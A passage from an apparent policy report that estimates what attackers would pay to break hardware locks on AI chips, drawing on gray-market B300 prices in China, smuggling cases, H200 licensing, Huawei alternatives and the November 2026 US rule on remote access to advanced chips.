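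Some attackers can still use their chips while they develop the break. A lawful owner can rent out a governed chip for permitted uses, and loses only the extra value that the forbidden use would have brought. A smuggled chip without a license earns nothing until the break is ready.

### Patches and revoked keys

So far, we have assumed that a break lasts for the rest of the chip's life. If the manufacturer can end the break at an earlier time D, the attacker collects rent only from T to D.

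Suppose rents fall by 30% a year and the break is ready after one year. Without a patch, the chip has about $60,000 of value left. If a patch defeats the break one year later, the attacker gets only $22,000 of that. A stronger lock that took two years to break, but that the manufacturer could never repair, would leave the attacker $38,000. In this example, patching the flaw within a year of the break reduces the attacker's payoff more than another year of tamper resistance would.

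A patch can't fix a flaw in permanent code, like the one in the Switch, and the owner of an unlocked chip has good reason to refuse an update. Designers can make chips reject older firmware by having each update permanently record the lowest version the chip will accept, but a chip that never installs the update won't have that record.

Refusing updates could make an unlocked chip obsolete sooner than a lawful one if new software eventually requires new firmware. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, credits software improvements with allowing old hardware to run the latest models, according to Computer Weekly's *Microsoft has already contracted GPUs to balance costs*. An attacker with good engineers might adapt new software to the old firmware, at least for a while.

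Revoking a key helps against a different kind of break, in which an attacker extracts a chip's secret key. A manufacturer that learns of the theft can add the key to a published list of keys that inspectors and license servers should reject. The attacker can then no longer use it to fake a location or the report of a training run. If the attacker uses the key to obtain three-month licenses, revocation limits any further use to three months, worth about $6,000 per chip in the example above. But the manufacturer has to discover which key was stolen, and if honest customers' chips depend on the same key, revoking it will disrupt their work too. Revocation does not stop a chip that an attacker has altered to run without a license.

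### When months matter more than rent

A six-month delay removes only 10% to 18% of the payoff in the flat and falling cases. That seems too little to justify an expensive lock, but the loss may be much larger for an attacker who wants to train a frontier model.

In the earlier example of a 100-day training run on 58,000 unlocked B300s, the model was worth about $52,000 per chip. Suppose this value halves with every six months of delay, because competitors keep releasing better models. A six-month delay would reduce it to about $26,000 per chip, and a one-year delay to about $13,000, which is not much more than the $11,000 in net rent that the same chip could earn in 100 days. The true halving time would depend on the attacker's market.

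The cluster also falls behind the largest training runs. If the cost of those runs kept growing 2.4 times a year, the rate Cottier and colleagues found, a cluster that could match the largest run today would cover about 65% of the cost of matching it in six months, 42% in a year and 17% in two years. The attacker would have to unlock more chips, train for longer or accept a weaker model.

Delay matters less to an attacker who does not need to be first. Training methods improve and become public, so matching last year's best model usually gets cheaper with time, and a company that only needs a good coding assistant may lose little by waiting. The loss is greatest for a developer trying to be first, or for a state that values a lead for reasons other than revenue. A government that wants to keep a rival from catching up could therefore value six months of delay at far more than the lost rent,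 even if it expects the lock to fail eventually.

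## What do gray-market prices say about the value of evading controls?

A company that can't legally buy or rent the newest chips may still be able to buy smuggled ones, and the price it pays is a more direct clue to what evading the controls is worth than any rent index. In early December 2026, resellers in China were asking about $3 million for a server with eight B300s, or about $375,000 per chip. The worked example used the same figure for the cost of the alternative.

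### The price of a B300 server in China

Most published prices come from interviews with traders. Reuters spoke to four anonymous industry sources for an April report carried by The Standard. The Financial Times interviewed several Chinese chip traders for a June article, which Diario Financiero published in Spanish as *Los chips de IA de Nvidia prohibidos duplican su precio*. The Chinese magazine Caijing followed brokers around Shenzhen for an October article, which Wallstreetcn republished as *倒卖B300*. In late November, a Washington Post correspondent asked for quotes at a Shenzhen electronics market, according to Tom's Hardware's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*. The South China Morning Post then spoke to three resellers, whose prices Freedom Bunker repeats.

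| Date | Price in China | In dollars | American price in the same report | Ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4 million yuan | $570,000 | $500,000 | 1.1 | Reuters, via The Standard |
| April 2026 | 7 million yuan | $1 million | $550,000 | 1.8 | Reuters, via The Standard |
| June 2026 | Over 8 million yuan | $1.1 million | $400,000 | 2.8 | Financial Times, via Diario Financiero |
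| October 10, 2026 | Over 17 million yuan | $2.5 million | $550,000 | 4.6 | Caijing, via Wallstreetcn |
| Late November 2026 | 20 million yuan and up | $3 million to $3.4 million | $500,000 to $600,000 | 5 to 7 | Washington Post, via Tom's Hardware |
| Early December 2026 | 22 million yuan | $3 million | $770,000 to $1.2 million | 2.5 to 4 | South China Morning Post, via Freedom Bunker |

The dollar amounts are the sources' own, except that the late 2025 figure assumes 7 yuan to the dollar and the October figure 6.7.

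Reuters' sources attributed the spring increase to strong demand and a crackdown on smuggling. The price then doubled again between June and October, before the United States restricted remote access in November.

The gray-market premium, the extra amount a controlled chip costs where it is banned, was once much smaller. In July 2025, a rack of eight B200s sold in China for 3 to 3.5 million yuan, about 50% more than in the United States, according to Financial Times figures in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips*. That was a premium of $17,500 to $20,000 per chip. Based on Reuters' figures, the premium on a B300 was about $9,000 in late 2025.

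Older and weaker hardware has become more expensive too. Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* reports that servers with A100s went from about 200,000 yuan in late 2025 to as much as 600,000 by June. If each server holds eight chips, 600,000 yuan is more than $10,000 per chip. A used A100 sold on eBay for $1,900 in March, although that price may not have included a server. The RTX 6000 Pro, a workstation card that startups use to run language models, rose from 50,000 yuan to 130,000 over the first half of the year.

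### Which American price to compare

The ratio in the table falls by about half between late November and early December, almost entirely because of the American price. The price in China hardly changed.

The lowest American figure, $400,000, is close to what a large customer paid in 2025. That December, the Japanese company Datasection announced that 10,000 B300s for a data center in Sydney would cost $521 million, according to ServerNews' *Японское неооблако Datasection предоставит китайской Tencent десятки тысяч подсанкционных чипов NVIDIA B200/B300*. That is about $52,000 per chip, or $417,000 for eight. Reuters put the price of a server at $550,000 by April, and Caijing gives the same amount as the factory price. The highest figures, $770,000 to $1.2 million, come from third-party listings in late 2026. They probably include a reseller's markup, and they follow a year of rising memory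 prices. The reports seldom specify how much memory, networking equipment or warranty cover each price includes.

A smuggler who orders many servers through a front company might pay around $550,000 for each, or $69,000 per chip, while somebody who buys a single server from a reseller might pay $1.2 million, or $150,000 per chip. At the Chinese price of $3 million per server, the premium is between $225,000 and $306,000 per chip, and a B300 costs 2.5 to 5.5 times as much in China as in the United States. The premium also depends on the exchange rate. At 6.7 yuan to the dollar, the Chinese price of 22 million yuan is nearly $3.3 million, which would raise the premium by about $35,000 per chip.

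### What a buyer would pay to unlock a chip

The gray-market premium covers the cost of getting chips past the seller's checks and across a border, plus some profit from scarcity. None of it pays for tampering, because today's smuggled chips have no lock to break.

The Chinese government causes part of that scarcity. The US has licensed H200 sales to some Chinese companies, but Chinese customs officers have orders to keep the chip out to help domestic manufacturers, according to the Financial Times. Buyers who can't get H200s compete for B300s. If China let the H200 in, the premium on the B300 might fall without any change in American enforcement.

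The premium can still help estimate what somebody would pay for a break. Suppose smugglers offered two B300s that differed only in that one had a working lock. A buyer would choose the locked chip only if buying and unlocking it cost less than buying the other one:

**most a buyer would pay for unlocking = price of an unlocked chip in China − cost of getting a locked chip there**

If smuggling were free and every chip survived the break, the answer would be the same $225,000 to $306,000. If one in ten chips didn't survive, as in the worked example, the range would fall to about $188,000 to $269,000, because the buyer would also have to pay for the ruined chips.

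The cost of smuggling is hard to establish. Prosecutors in Taiwan allege that one group made about $21 million by sending 74 B300 servers to Chinese customers, according to World Journal's *中國網紅秀Nvidia禁售伺服器 喊價300萬元 比美國貴5倍*. That is roughly $35,000 per chip. The full cost is probably higher, since it also includes transport and other middlemen's charges, and the group may have sold its servers before the largest price increases. The next table uses that figure and two higher assumptions.

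| Smuggling cost per chip | Most a buyer would pay for unlocking, if the chip costs $69,000 abroad | The same, if the chip costs $150,000 abroad |
|---|---|---|
| $35,000 | $271,000 | $190,000 |
| $100,000 | $206,000 | $125,000 |
| $200,000 | $106,000 | $25,000 |

If smugglers compete freely, the price of a smuggled chip should settle near the cost of buying and smuggling it, including compensation for the risk of prison. A locked chip would cost almost as much to bring in as an unlocked one, leaving little of that price to pay for unlocking it. The premium would be a payment for smuggling, whether or not the chip had a lock.

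The reward for breaking a lock is much higher when the lock replaces export controls than when it only supplements them. Suppose the United States trusted the lock enough to allow B300s into China on condition that a license limited what they could do. A Chinese company could then buy one for perhaps $69,000 with no smuggling cost, and almost the whole $306,000 would be available to pay for breaking the lock.

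The owner of a chip that is already in China and has no permitted use might pay even more to unlock it. The money spent on buying and smuggling the chip can't be recovered, so the owner could rationally spend up to $375,000 to avoid buying another.

Effective locks on all new chips would also raise the price of unlocked chips already in circulation, because no more would arrive. According to World Journal, one trader told the New York Post that a B300 server could reach $4.5 million within two months as supplies ran out. That would be more than $560,000 per chip, though a trader with chips to sell has an interest in predicting high prices.

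### Asking prices and actual sales

All these calculations depend on a price that few people may be paying. A broker whom Caijing calls Zhou Zijie flew to Shenzhen in August to look for B300s. He heard that someone with servers for sale was staying at a hotel, and found 40 or 50 people waiting there, all middlemen like him. After two months he hadn't completed a sale. The closest he came was an offer from an owner who would sell him one server only if he also signed a contract for eight more to be delivered later.

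Some buyers, like some sellers, are fake. One buyer sent Zhou a forged record of bank transfers to prove that he had the money. When dozens of brokers repeat the same offer, there may be only one server for sale, or none. The Financial Times also heard of middlemen who took deposits for servers they couldn't get.

Servers contracted for later delivery were much cheaper than those for immediate sale. A contract that Caijing saw on September 8 priced a B300 server at 10.3 million yuan, including tax, with delivery in four to eight weeks. That month, sellers quoted over 15 million yuan for servers already in Shenzhen. Assuming a server cost $550,000 abroad, the September premium was about $123,000 per chip at the contract price and about $211,000 at the price for immediate sale.

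Neither price is clearly the right one. The contract was cheaper partly because the seller might never deliver. Caijing gives the example of a seller who agrees to deliver a server for 7 million yuan and finds that it is worth 13 million when it arrives. Even after paying a 30% penalty, the seller would make 3.9 million yuan more by selling to somebody else. The 10.3 million yuan therefore bought only a chance of receiving a server, and guaranteed delivery would have cost more.

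Loan documents offer evidence that doesn't come from sellers. In November 2026, a Shanghai company pledged a rack of 72 GB300s as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan, or nearly $200,000 per chip, according to filings that Bloomberg found and that The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* describes. Banks usually lend less than the collateral is worth, which would put the chip's value even higher, although this bank may have relied mainly on the borrower's income. The rack's value also includes processors and fast links. Even so, the loan per chip was well above the American price of a B300, so the bank was probably not valuing the rack at American prices.

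Other filings show that some sales went through. *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang*, by Zhao, Wee and colleagues, reports that a New York Times review found nearly 400 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at three connected Chinese companies. Most contained H100s or H200s, and only 28 had Blackwell chips. This is good evidence that restricted servers reach Chinese data centers, but not of what a large order of B300s would cost in December.

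Buyers who do find a server take other risks. Traders at the Shenzhen market show the goods only after the customer pays something in advance, according to the Russian news site The Insider, so a buyer may discover too late that parts are damaged or counterfeit. Nvidia won't repair or support the machine, and Reuters found that many Chinese technology companies avoid owning Nvidia hardware directly because they fear American sanctions. These drawbacks reduce what people will pay, so a legal B300 with a warranty might be worth more in China than a smuggled one. They have less effect on what people would pay to unlock a smuggled chip, because the chip would still have the same drawbacks once unlocked.

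Tax can make the premium look larger than it is. Mainland China charges 13% value-added tax on ordinary goods imported from Hong Kong. If the $3 million price includes this tax, about $43,000 of the price per chip is tax, which a Chinese business could usually deduct from the tax on its own sales.

### How many buyers would pay this much

Even a genuine sale price measures the value of only the last few chips sold. The most eager buyers would have paid more, and those who didn't buy thought the price was too high. According to The Insider, a Shenzhen trader told the Washington Post that demand would be very low above a certain price, which would be bad for business. Reuters found that companies were giving up on buying and looking for servers to rent as early as April, when the price was a third of what it is now.

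If a break unlocked thousands of chips, sellers would have to find buyers well beyond the most eager ones. Prices in 2025 give some idea of what happens when supply is plentiful. The Financial Times estimated that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips reached China in three months. At about $450,000 for eight B200s, $1 billion would buy nearly 18,000 of them. A B200 rack cost 4 million yuan in mid-May, when the chips first became available in large numbers, but the price fell to between 3 and 3.5 million by July, according to Bug's *Milijardu dolara Nvidijinih čipova u Kini i nakon izvoznih kontrola*.

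Demand has grown since then, so the same number of chips would probably sell for more today. But Chinese buyers would have to spend $6.75 billion in three months to buy 18,000 B300s at $375,000 each. So it would be a mistake to value a break by multiplying today's premium by the number of chips it could unlock.

A cheap break would also lower the gray-market price that made it attractive. Suppose a locked chip costs $70,000 abroad and $35,000 to smuggle, and the break has the same costs and yield as in the worked example. Each working chip then costs about $119,000, excluding the $20 million fixed cost.

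| Price of an unlocked chip in China | Chips needed to recover the fixed cost |
|---|---|
| $375,000 | 78 |
| $200,000 | About 250 |
| $130,000 | 1,800 |

The only reseller with the method could sell slowly to keep the price high. If the method became public, other resellers would compete and push the price down toward $119,000. Most of the benefit would then go to the companies using the chips, and the original developer might not recover the fixed cost. That risk could discourage a commercial attacker, but not one that wanted the compute for itself.

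### Do rents support the price?

If a B300 is worth $375,000 in China, companies there should also be willing to pay a high rent for it. GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China* reported that in 2024, Nvidia's banned chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States because smugglers had brought in so many. By June 2026, Chinese rents matched American ones and sometimes exceeded them, especially for Blackwell chips, according to the Financial Times.

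Those rents were still far from extraordinary. According to Reuters, a B300 server cost up to 190,000 yuan a month on a one-year contract in April, which is just under $5 per chip-hour. H100 rents had risen 20% to 30% since October 2025, according to sources in TrendForce's *NVIDIA H100 Rentals in China Reportedly Up 20%–30% as Token Demand Surges*, less than the 38% that SemiAnalysis found for one-year contracts. In August, the price-reporting company SMM listed the H200 at 140,000 yuan a month (*H200 price rises to 140,000 yuan/month*, 2026), which is about $3.60 per chip-hour if the price is for an eight-chip server.

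Chinese chips are much cheaper to rent than Nvidia's. SMM's *Huawei 910B2 Exit Dilemma* (2026) reports that servers with eight Huawei 910B accelerators rented for 13,500 to 22,000 yuan a month in July, or about $0.35 to $0.57 per chip-hour. A 910B has roughly a third of the H200's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic but rents for a tenth to a sixth as much, so customers are evidently paying extra for Nvidia's memory and software as well as its speed.

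In April, a buyer who paid 7 million yuan for a B300 server and rented it out for 190,000 yuan a month could expect to recover the purchase price in about three years, before running costs. At 22 million yuan, the same rent would take nearly ten years. A three-year payback would require rent of around 600,000 yuan a month, or $15 per chip-hour. One reseller told the South China Morning Post that B300 rents in China had risen by nearly 10% since mid-November, but no published rent comes close to $15.

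The gap is hard to explain, because many servers seem to belong to companies that buy them to rent out. One investor told Caijing that her data center in Guizhou, which has 64 B300 servers, rents all its machines to one large internet company. She bought before prices rose sharply, but later buyers may be speculating that prices will keep rising. Rents may also have risen far more than anyone has reported, since one reseller said that B300 servers had long been out of stock even for rent. But the simplest explanation is that some of the 22 million yuan quotes never lead to a sale.

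Renting abroad would be a much better deal for any company still allowed to do it. Freedom Bunker calculates that $3 million would rent eight B300s for about 52,000 hours, or roughly six years of continuous use, at the late-November price of $7.19 per chip-hour. A buyer who spent the $3 million on eight B300s instead would need more than seven years to recover it in saved rent, after subtracting the running costs estimated earlier. By then, the chips would probably be well past their most valuable years.

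The November restrictions on remote access only partly explain why buyers are willing to buy anyway. Chinese companies can no longer easily rent large numbers of chips abroad, but on October 10, when they still could, a server in Shenzhen already cost as much as 4.7 years of foreign rent. Some buyers may have expected the restrictions, or had data that they couldn't send abroad. Others may not have wanted a foreign company to know what they were computing, and they would have reason to pay for a break even if renting abroad were legal and cheap.

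## What would the same compute cost without breaking a chip?

The break-even condition implies that nobody will pay more to break a chip than the same compute costs elsewhere. A stronger lock therefore makes no difference to a company that already has a cheaper way to get compute, until that option is gone.

Governments can open or close a route to compute much faster than a manufacturer can redesign a chip. In 2026 the United States twice changed what compute a Chinese company could legally obtain, in January for purchases and in November for rentals. A chip sold in either month may run for five years or more. A designer therefore has to judge a lock against the routes that will exist over the chip's working life, and those routes are hard to predict.

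### Chips already in use

Almost none of the AI chips in use today have a governance function that could stop them from running. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that companies bought about 20 million H100-equivalents between 2022 and the end of 2025, and that about 9 million of them are available to rent. An H100-equivalent is enough hardware to match the peak speed of one H100.

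Most of this stock belongs to companies that are unlikely to sell it to a smuggler. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. About 10% of the compute added since 2022 has ended up in China, including Chinese-made chips. If that share applies to the 20 million, China had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents with no lock to break. Their owners are using most of them, but some are for rent.

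If every new chip had a lock, chips without locks would soon provide only a small share of the world's compute. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If the total stock grew at that rate, chips without locks would account for 40% of the world's compute after one year, 16% after two and 6% after three, even if none wore out. This would eventually hinder a developer trying to match the largest training runs, but it would be much less of an obstacle to a buyer who needed only 10,000 H100s, because that is one in every 2,000 of the chips sold by the end of 2025.

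The Chip Security Act would also let the stock of ungoverned chips keep growing, since it exempts chips inside the United States. A smuggler could pose as an American customer, buy chips without a security mechanism and ship them abroad. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes a Florida case in which prosecutors allege that two men set up a fake real estate company in Tampa and sent 400 A100s to China through Thailand and Malaysia.

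### Smuggling and shell companies

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI compute. The 90% confidence range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch combined two estimates. The first, with a median of 530,000, adds up the publicly alleged cases and adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The second multiplies the likely number of Chinese vendors by their likely sales, which gives 700,000. The final estimate is so uncertain mainly because Epoch puts the share of smuggling that is detected anywhere from 10% to 80%.

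China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, although trade statistics can disagree for reasons other than smuggling.

The largest criminal case involves Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that he and two others used a company in Southeast Asia as a front. The company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and at least $510 million of them allegedly went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. To fool inspectors, the group allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas and used a hair dryer to move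 serial number labels onto them.

One of the three, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026, according to *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the third man has not appeared in court. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

Epoch AI estimates that the $2.5 billion bought about 80,000 chips, equivalent to 141,000 H100s, which works out to about $31,000 per chip at the manufacturer's price. Epoch assumes that between half and all of the chips reached China, and notes that smuggled chips could resell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. The markup at the time may therefore have been $16,000 to $31,000 per chip, far below the premiums resellers were asking in late 2026.

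The second large case is still only suspected. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch counts the missing 50,000 as 111,000 H100-equivalents and allows that none of them may have gone to China. In November 2026, the Justice and Commerce Departments confirmed a criminal investigation, but Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* notes that they announced no charges against the company or its former chief executive. Megaspeed told NPR that its business is lawful. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, but a Malaysian subsidiary allegedly kept receiving large shipments for another eight months, according to a New York Times investigation described in Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation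 into Singapore company*.

Smuggling can also fail. Gerut describes an alleged group that ordered 750 servers for $170 million in October 2023, but a company's compliance checks blocked the sale. A second order, for 500 servers, also failed. A buyer who relies on a single large shipment could therefore lose months, even if nobody goes to prison.

The chance of prison affects the smuggler more than the buyer. Conspiring to violate American export controls carries a maximum sentence of 20 years, but selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so a Chinese company can let others do the smuggling and pay for their risk in the price of the chips. Detection also tends to come late, and an indictment doesn't recover the chips. Prosecutors charged Liaw and the others in March 2026, about ten months after the $510 million of servers allegedly left for China.

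A governance function could make this route more expensive even if it never disabled a chip. A replica server that fools a human inspector can't pass a cryptographic location check, so the smuggler would have to leave a working chip behind, extract its key, or find a customer willing to take chips that the exporter knows are missing.

### The H200 under license

Some Chinese companies may be able to buy a weaker chip legally. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, went from refusing export licenses by default to considering them case by case for Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips (*Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*, 2026). The United States raised tariffs on the same class of chips at the same time, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review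 Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026).

The conditions limit how many chips can be sold and who can use them. The rule, published in the Federal Register, caps shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the number shipped to American customers. It also requires the buyer to screen anyone who will use the chips remotely, and it keeps existing bans on military users. A company with military ties would have to get its compute another way.

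*When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that the rule could permit exports of up to one million chips. That would be a large supply of useful hardware. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100 and more memory, and IFP found that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters in December 2025 mainly used chips of that generation.

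The route has supplied very little so far. Nvidia said in August that its revenue from Chinese data centers was near zero, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. China's own limits on Nvidia imports are part of the reason.

If Chinese companies could buy H200s freely, few of them would pay much to unlock a B300 for work that the H200 could do. There would then be less tampering, but only because the United States had already sold them much of the compute that the lock was supposed to keep from them.

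### Chinese chips

Huawei makes the main domestic alternative. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips* says that Huawei's best available chip, the Ascend 910C, has about 60% of the H100's performance. Matching 10,000 H100s on paper therefore takes about 16,700 Ascend 910Cs. The article also says that Huawei plans to release a chip close to the H200 at the end of 2027.

Comparing peak speeds overstates what customers get from Huawei's chips, because Nvidia's software is more mature and a job split across more chips spends more time exchanging data. Huawei's older 910B has a third of the H200's peak speed, and at July's rents it cost between $1.05 and $1.71 per H100-equivalent hour. If customers could use only half as large a share of the 910B's peak speed as of an H100's, the price of useful computation would double to between $2.10 and $3.42. Sarı's median reserved price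 for an H100 was $3.26 in November, so Huawei's chips may cost no more than Nvidia's for the same work, provided that they can run it at all.

Supply is the larger problem. The H200 article cites a CNAS average of several forecasts that puts Huawei's 2026 output at 390,000 H200-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia this year, and that this share could fall to about 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2.

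American law also discourages customers elsewhere from using these chips. BIS guidance from May 2025 presumes that the 910B, 910C and 910D violate export controls, so anyone who buys, finances or uses them takes a legal risk in any country (Crowell & Moring, *U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule*, 2025). The risk is small for a company that operates only in China and much larger for one with American customers or bank accounts.

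### Needing less compute

A developer can also reduce the computation it needs through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. The new model learns some of the stronger model's abilities for much less than they cost to develop. In February 2026, the AI developer Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If each answer averaged 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and cost $15 per million tokens, the answers would have cost about $480,000 in total, which is less than the price of even a small cluster.

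Distillation still requires a capable model to start from and chips to train it on. It also depends on access to somebody else's model, which the owner can cut off, and it is better suited to catching up than to taking the lead.

Stealing a model would save more. Training produces a set of numbers called weights, and anyone with a copy can run the model without repeating the training, which would cost about $1 billion at current rents for a model like Grok 4. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up about a terabyte, which fits in the memory of a single server with eight B300s. But one server can answer only a limited number of users at a time, so a thief would still need many chips to offer the model to millions of people or run thousands of copies for research.

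Both methods reduce the value of unlocking a whole training cluster, but they may increase the value of unlocking a few hundred chips, because a developer with a good model can immediately use even a small number of servers.

### Renting abroad and the November rule

Until November 2026, the easiest way for a Chinese company to get large amounts of Nvidia compute was usually to rent it in another country. BIS guidance confirmed that the company needed a license to buy the chips through a foreign subsidiary (Crowell & Moring, *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau-headquartered entities*). But it could rent them from a data center in Malaysia, for example, and avoid the risks of smuggling. One Malaysian data center, due to open in 2027 with hundreds of millions of dollars of Nvidia servers, was reportedly going to supply a large Chinese technology company (Hindustan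 Times, *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*).

Under a new rule that took effect on November 19, a supplier needs a license to provide advanced chips to a foreign data center if it knows that the data center gives certain companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", or TPP. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in one of 22 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

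A chip's TPP is its peak number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Each multiplication and each addition counts as one operation. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 15,832. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that a data center reaches the threshold with 758 H100s, 334 B200s or 223 B300s.

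TPP overstates the speed of newer chips for some kinds of training. The B300's TPP of 54,000 is 3.4 times the H100's because the B300's score is based on its very fast 4-bit arithmetic. In the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, the B300 is only about 2.3 times as fast. A Chinese customer that has to stay below the threshold can therefore do about 50% more 16-bit training with 757 H100s than with 222 B300s.

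A supplier must find out whether the data center checks who owns its customers. If the data center can't or won't provide enough information, BIS will presume that the supplier knew about the prohibited use. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), a license is also necessary when someone uses the remote chips to train or supply models for a covered company, so a covered company can't avoid the rule by paying another company to do the training.

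Data centers that already serve covered companies above the threshold have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after the effective date, to get a license. Those that don't could face future export restrictions, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). BIS will review applications case by case, so some Chinese customers may keep their access.

The rule also makes it harder to ship chips to places where smugglers have operated. Suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the chips are for. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the supplier reports its shipments each month. Holland & Knight describes a separate license requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies.

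The rule doesn't cover data centers inside the United States, since chips installed there have never left the country. An American provider could still identify a Chinese customer and cut it off. The rule also exempts computing used only to rank or recommend products and content, and it may not survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had previously said cloud computing services fell outside its regulations, and had asked Congress for new authority over remote access in a bill that hasn't passed.

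A customer could also divide its computing among many small data centers. Getting 10,000 H100s this way would take 14 data centers, each just below the threshold and serving no other covered company. That might work for separate experiments or for running finished models. But the rule adds together "linked" data centers that share resources or workloads, so the customer couldn't lawfully combine all 14 for one large training run without a license.

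### What closing the rental route does to the payoff

Suppose a company wants B300s for two years. Renting one continuously at $7.19 an hour costs about $126,000. Running an owned chip for that time would cost about $23,000, so renting is equivalent to paying about $103,000 for a chip that is worth nothing after two years. Suppose the company could also buy a locked B300 for $70,000 and break it at the costs in the worked example, which come to $80,000 per working chip plus a fixed $20 million.

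The table shows how the incentive to develop the break changes when renting is no longer possible and the next alternative is a $375,000 gray-market chip.

| Situation | Most the company would pay per chip | Chips needed for the break to pay | Fixed cost that would deter a buyer of 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company can rent abroad | $103,000 | About 860 | $23 million |
| Company can't rent, and values each chip at $150,000 | $150,000 | 286 | $70 million |
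| Company can't rent, and values each chip at more than $375,000 | $375,000 | 68 | $295 million |

Only the alternative to the break changes between rows. Before the rule, a company that wanted 500 chips would have rented them, but now it would have reason to attack the lock. To still deter a buyer of 1,000 chips who valued each at $150,000, the government would need the fixed cost of the break to be about three times as high as before.

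For now, a company that loses its rental contract is more likely to turn to smugglers than to tamper with chips. Once most new chips have locks, ending rentals would push some of that demand toward tampering. A government that plans to restrict rentals should therefore choose the strength of the locks as if renting were impossible, even if renting is still cheap when engineers design the chip.

### One buyer seeking 10,000 H100s

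The costs of these routes are easier to compare for a single order. Suppose a Chinese company wants the equivalent of 10,000 H100s for two years, which is about 4,400 B300s in 16-bit arithmetic. The estimates in the next table include running costs but exclude the hardware's resale value, so they somewhat overstate the cost of buying.

They rely on the following assumptions:

- Rented H100s abroad cost Sarı's reserved price of $3.26 an hour, and rented H200s in China cost the $3.60 that SMM's August price implies.
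- A licensed H200 costs $40,000, including tariffs and its share of a server.
- Huawei 910Bs cost $0.35 to $0.57 an hour, and the company needs 60,000 of them because it can use only half as much of their peak speed.
- A smuggled B300 costs $69,000 abroad and another $35,000 to $200,000 to bring in.
- Running costs for hardware the company owns are $9,500 a year for each H200 and $11,300 for each B300, as in the earlier estimates of net rent.

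The routes appear in order of cost, based on the midpoint of each range. The ranking by scale is a judgment about how much compute one buyer could get in December 2026.

| Route | Two-year cost | Rank by scale | Evidence on scale | Main delay or risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent Huawei 910Bs in China | $370–600 million | 2 | Needs about 5% of Huawei's estimated 2026 output | Months of software work |
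| Rent H100s abroad | $570 million | 4 | 757 H100s per data center without a license | Provider may end service |
| Buy licensed H200s | $590 million | 6 | Up to a million on paper, almost none so far | Either government may refuse |
| Rent H200s already in China | $630 million | 3 | About 2 million H100-equivalents of all types, mostly in use | Few large clusters free at once |
| Smuggle B300s through a shell company | $560 million–1.3 billion | 1 | One alleged scheme bought 141,000 H100-equivalents | Blocked orders, seizure, no repairs |
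| Buy B300s from resellers in China | $1.75 billion | 5 | Brokers struggle to complete single sales | Fraud, no repairs |

The four cheapest routes are too close in cost for their order to be reliable. For example, renting H100s abroad would cost about $410 million, and might come first, at the $2.35 an hour that SemiAnalysis found for one-year contracts in March. The routes differ much more in scale. Licensed H200s would move from last place to first if both governments allowed them in, and renting abroad ranked far higher before November.

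With the costs from the worked example, breaking 4,400 locked B300s would cost about $470 million if the company could import them legally for $70,000 each, which is cheaper than most of the routes in the table. If it had to smuggle the locked chips in at $35,000 each, the total would rise to about $640 million. Smuggling unlocked B300s at the same rate would cost $560 million, so a company already willing to smuggle would have no reason to break locks while it could still find new unlocked chips.

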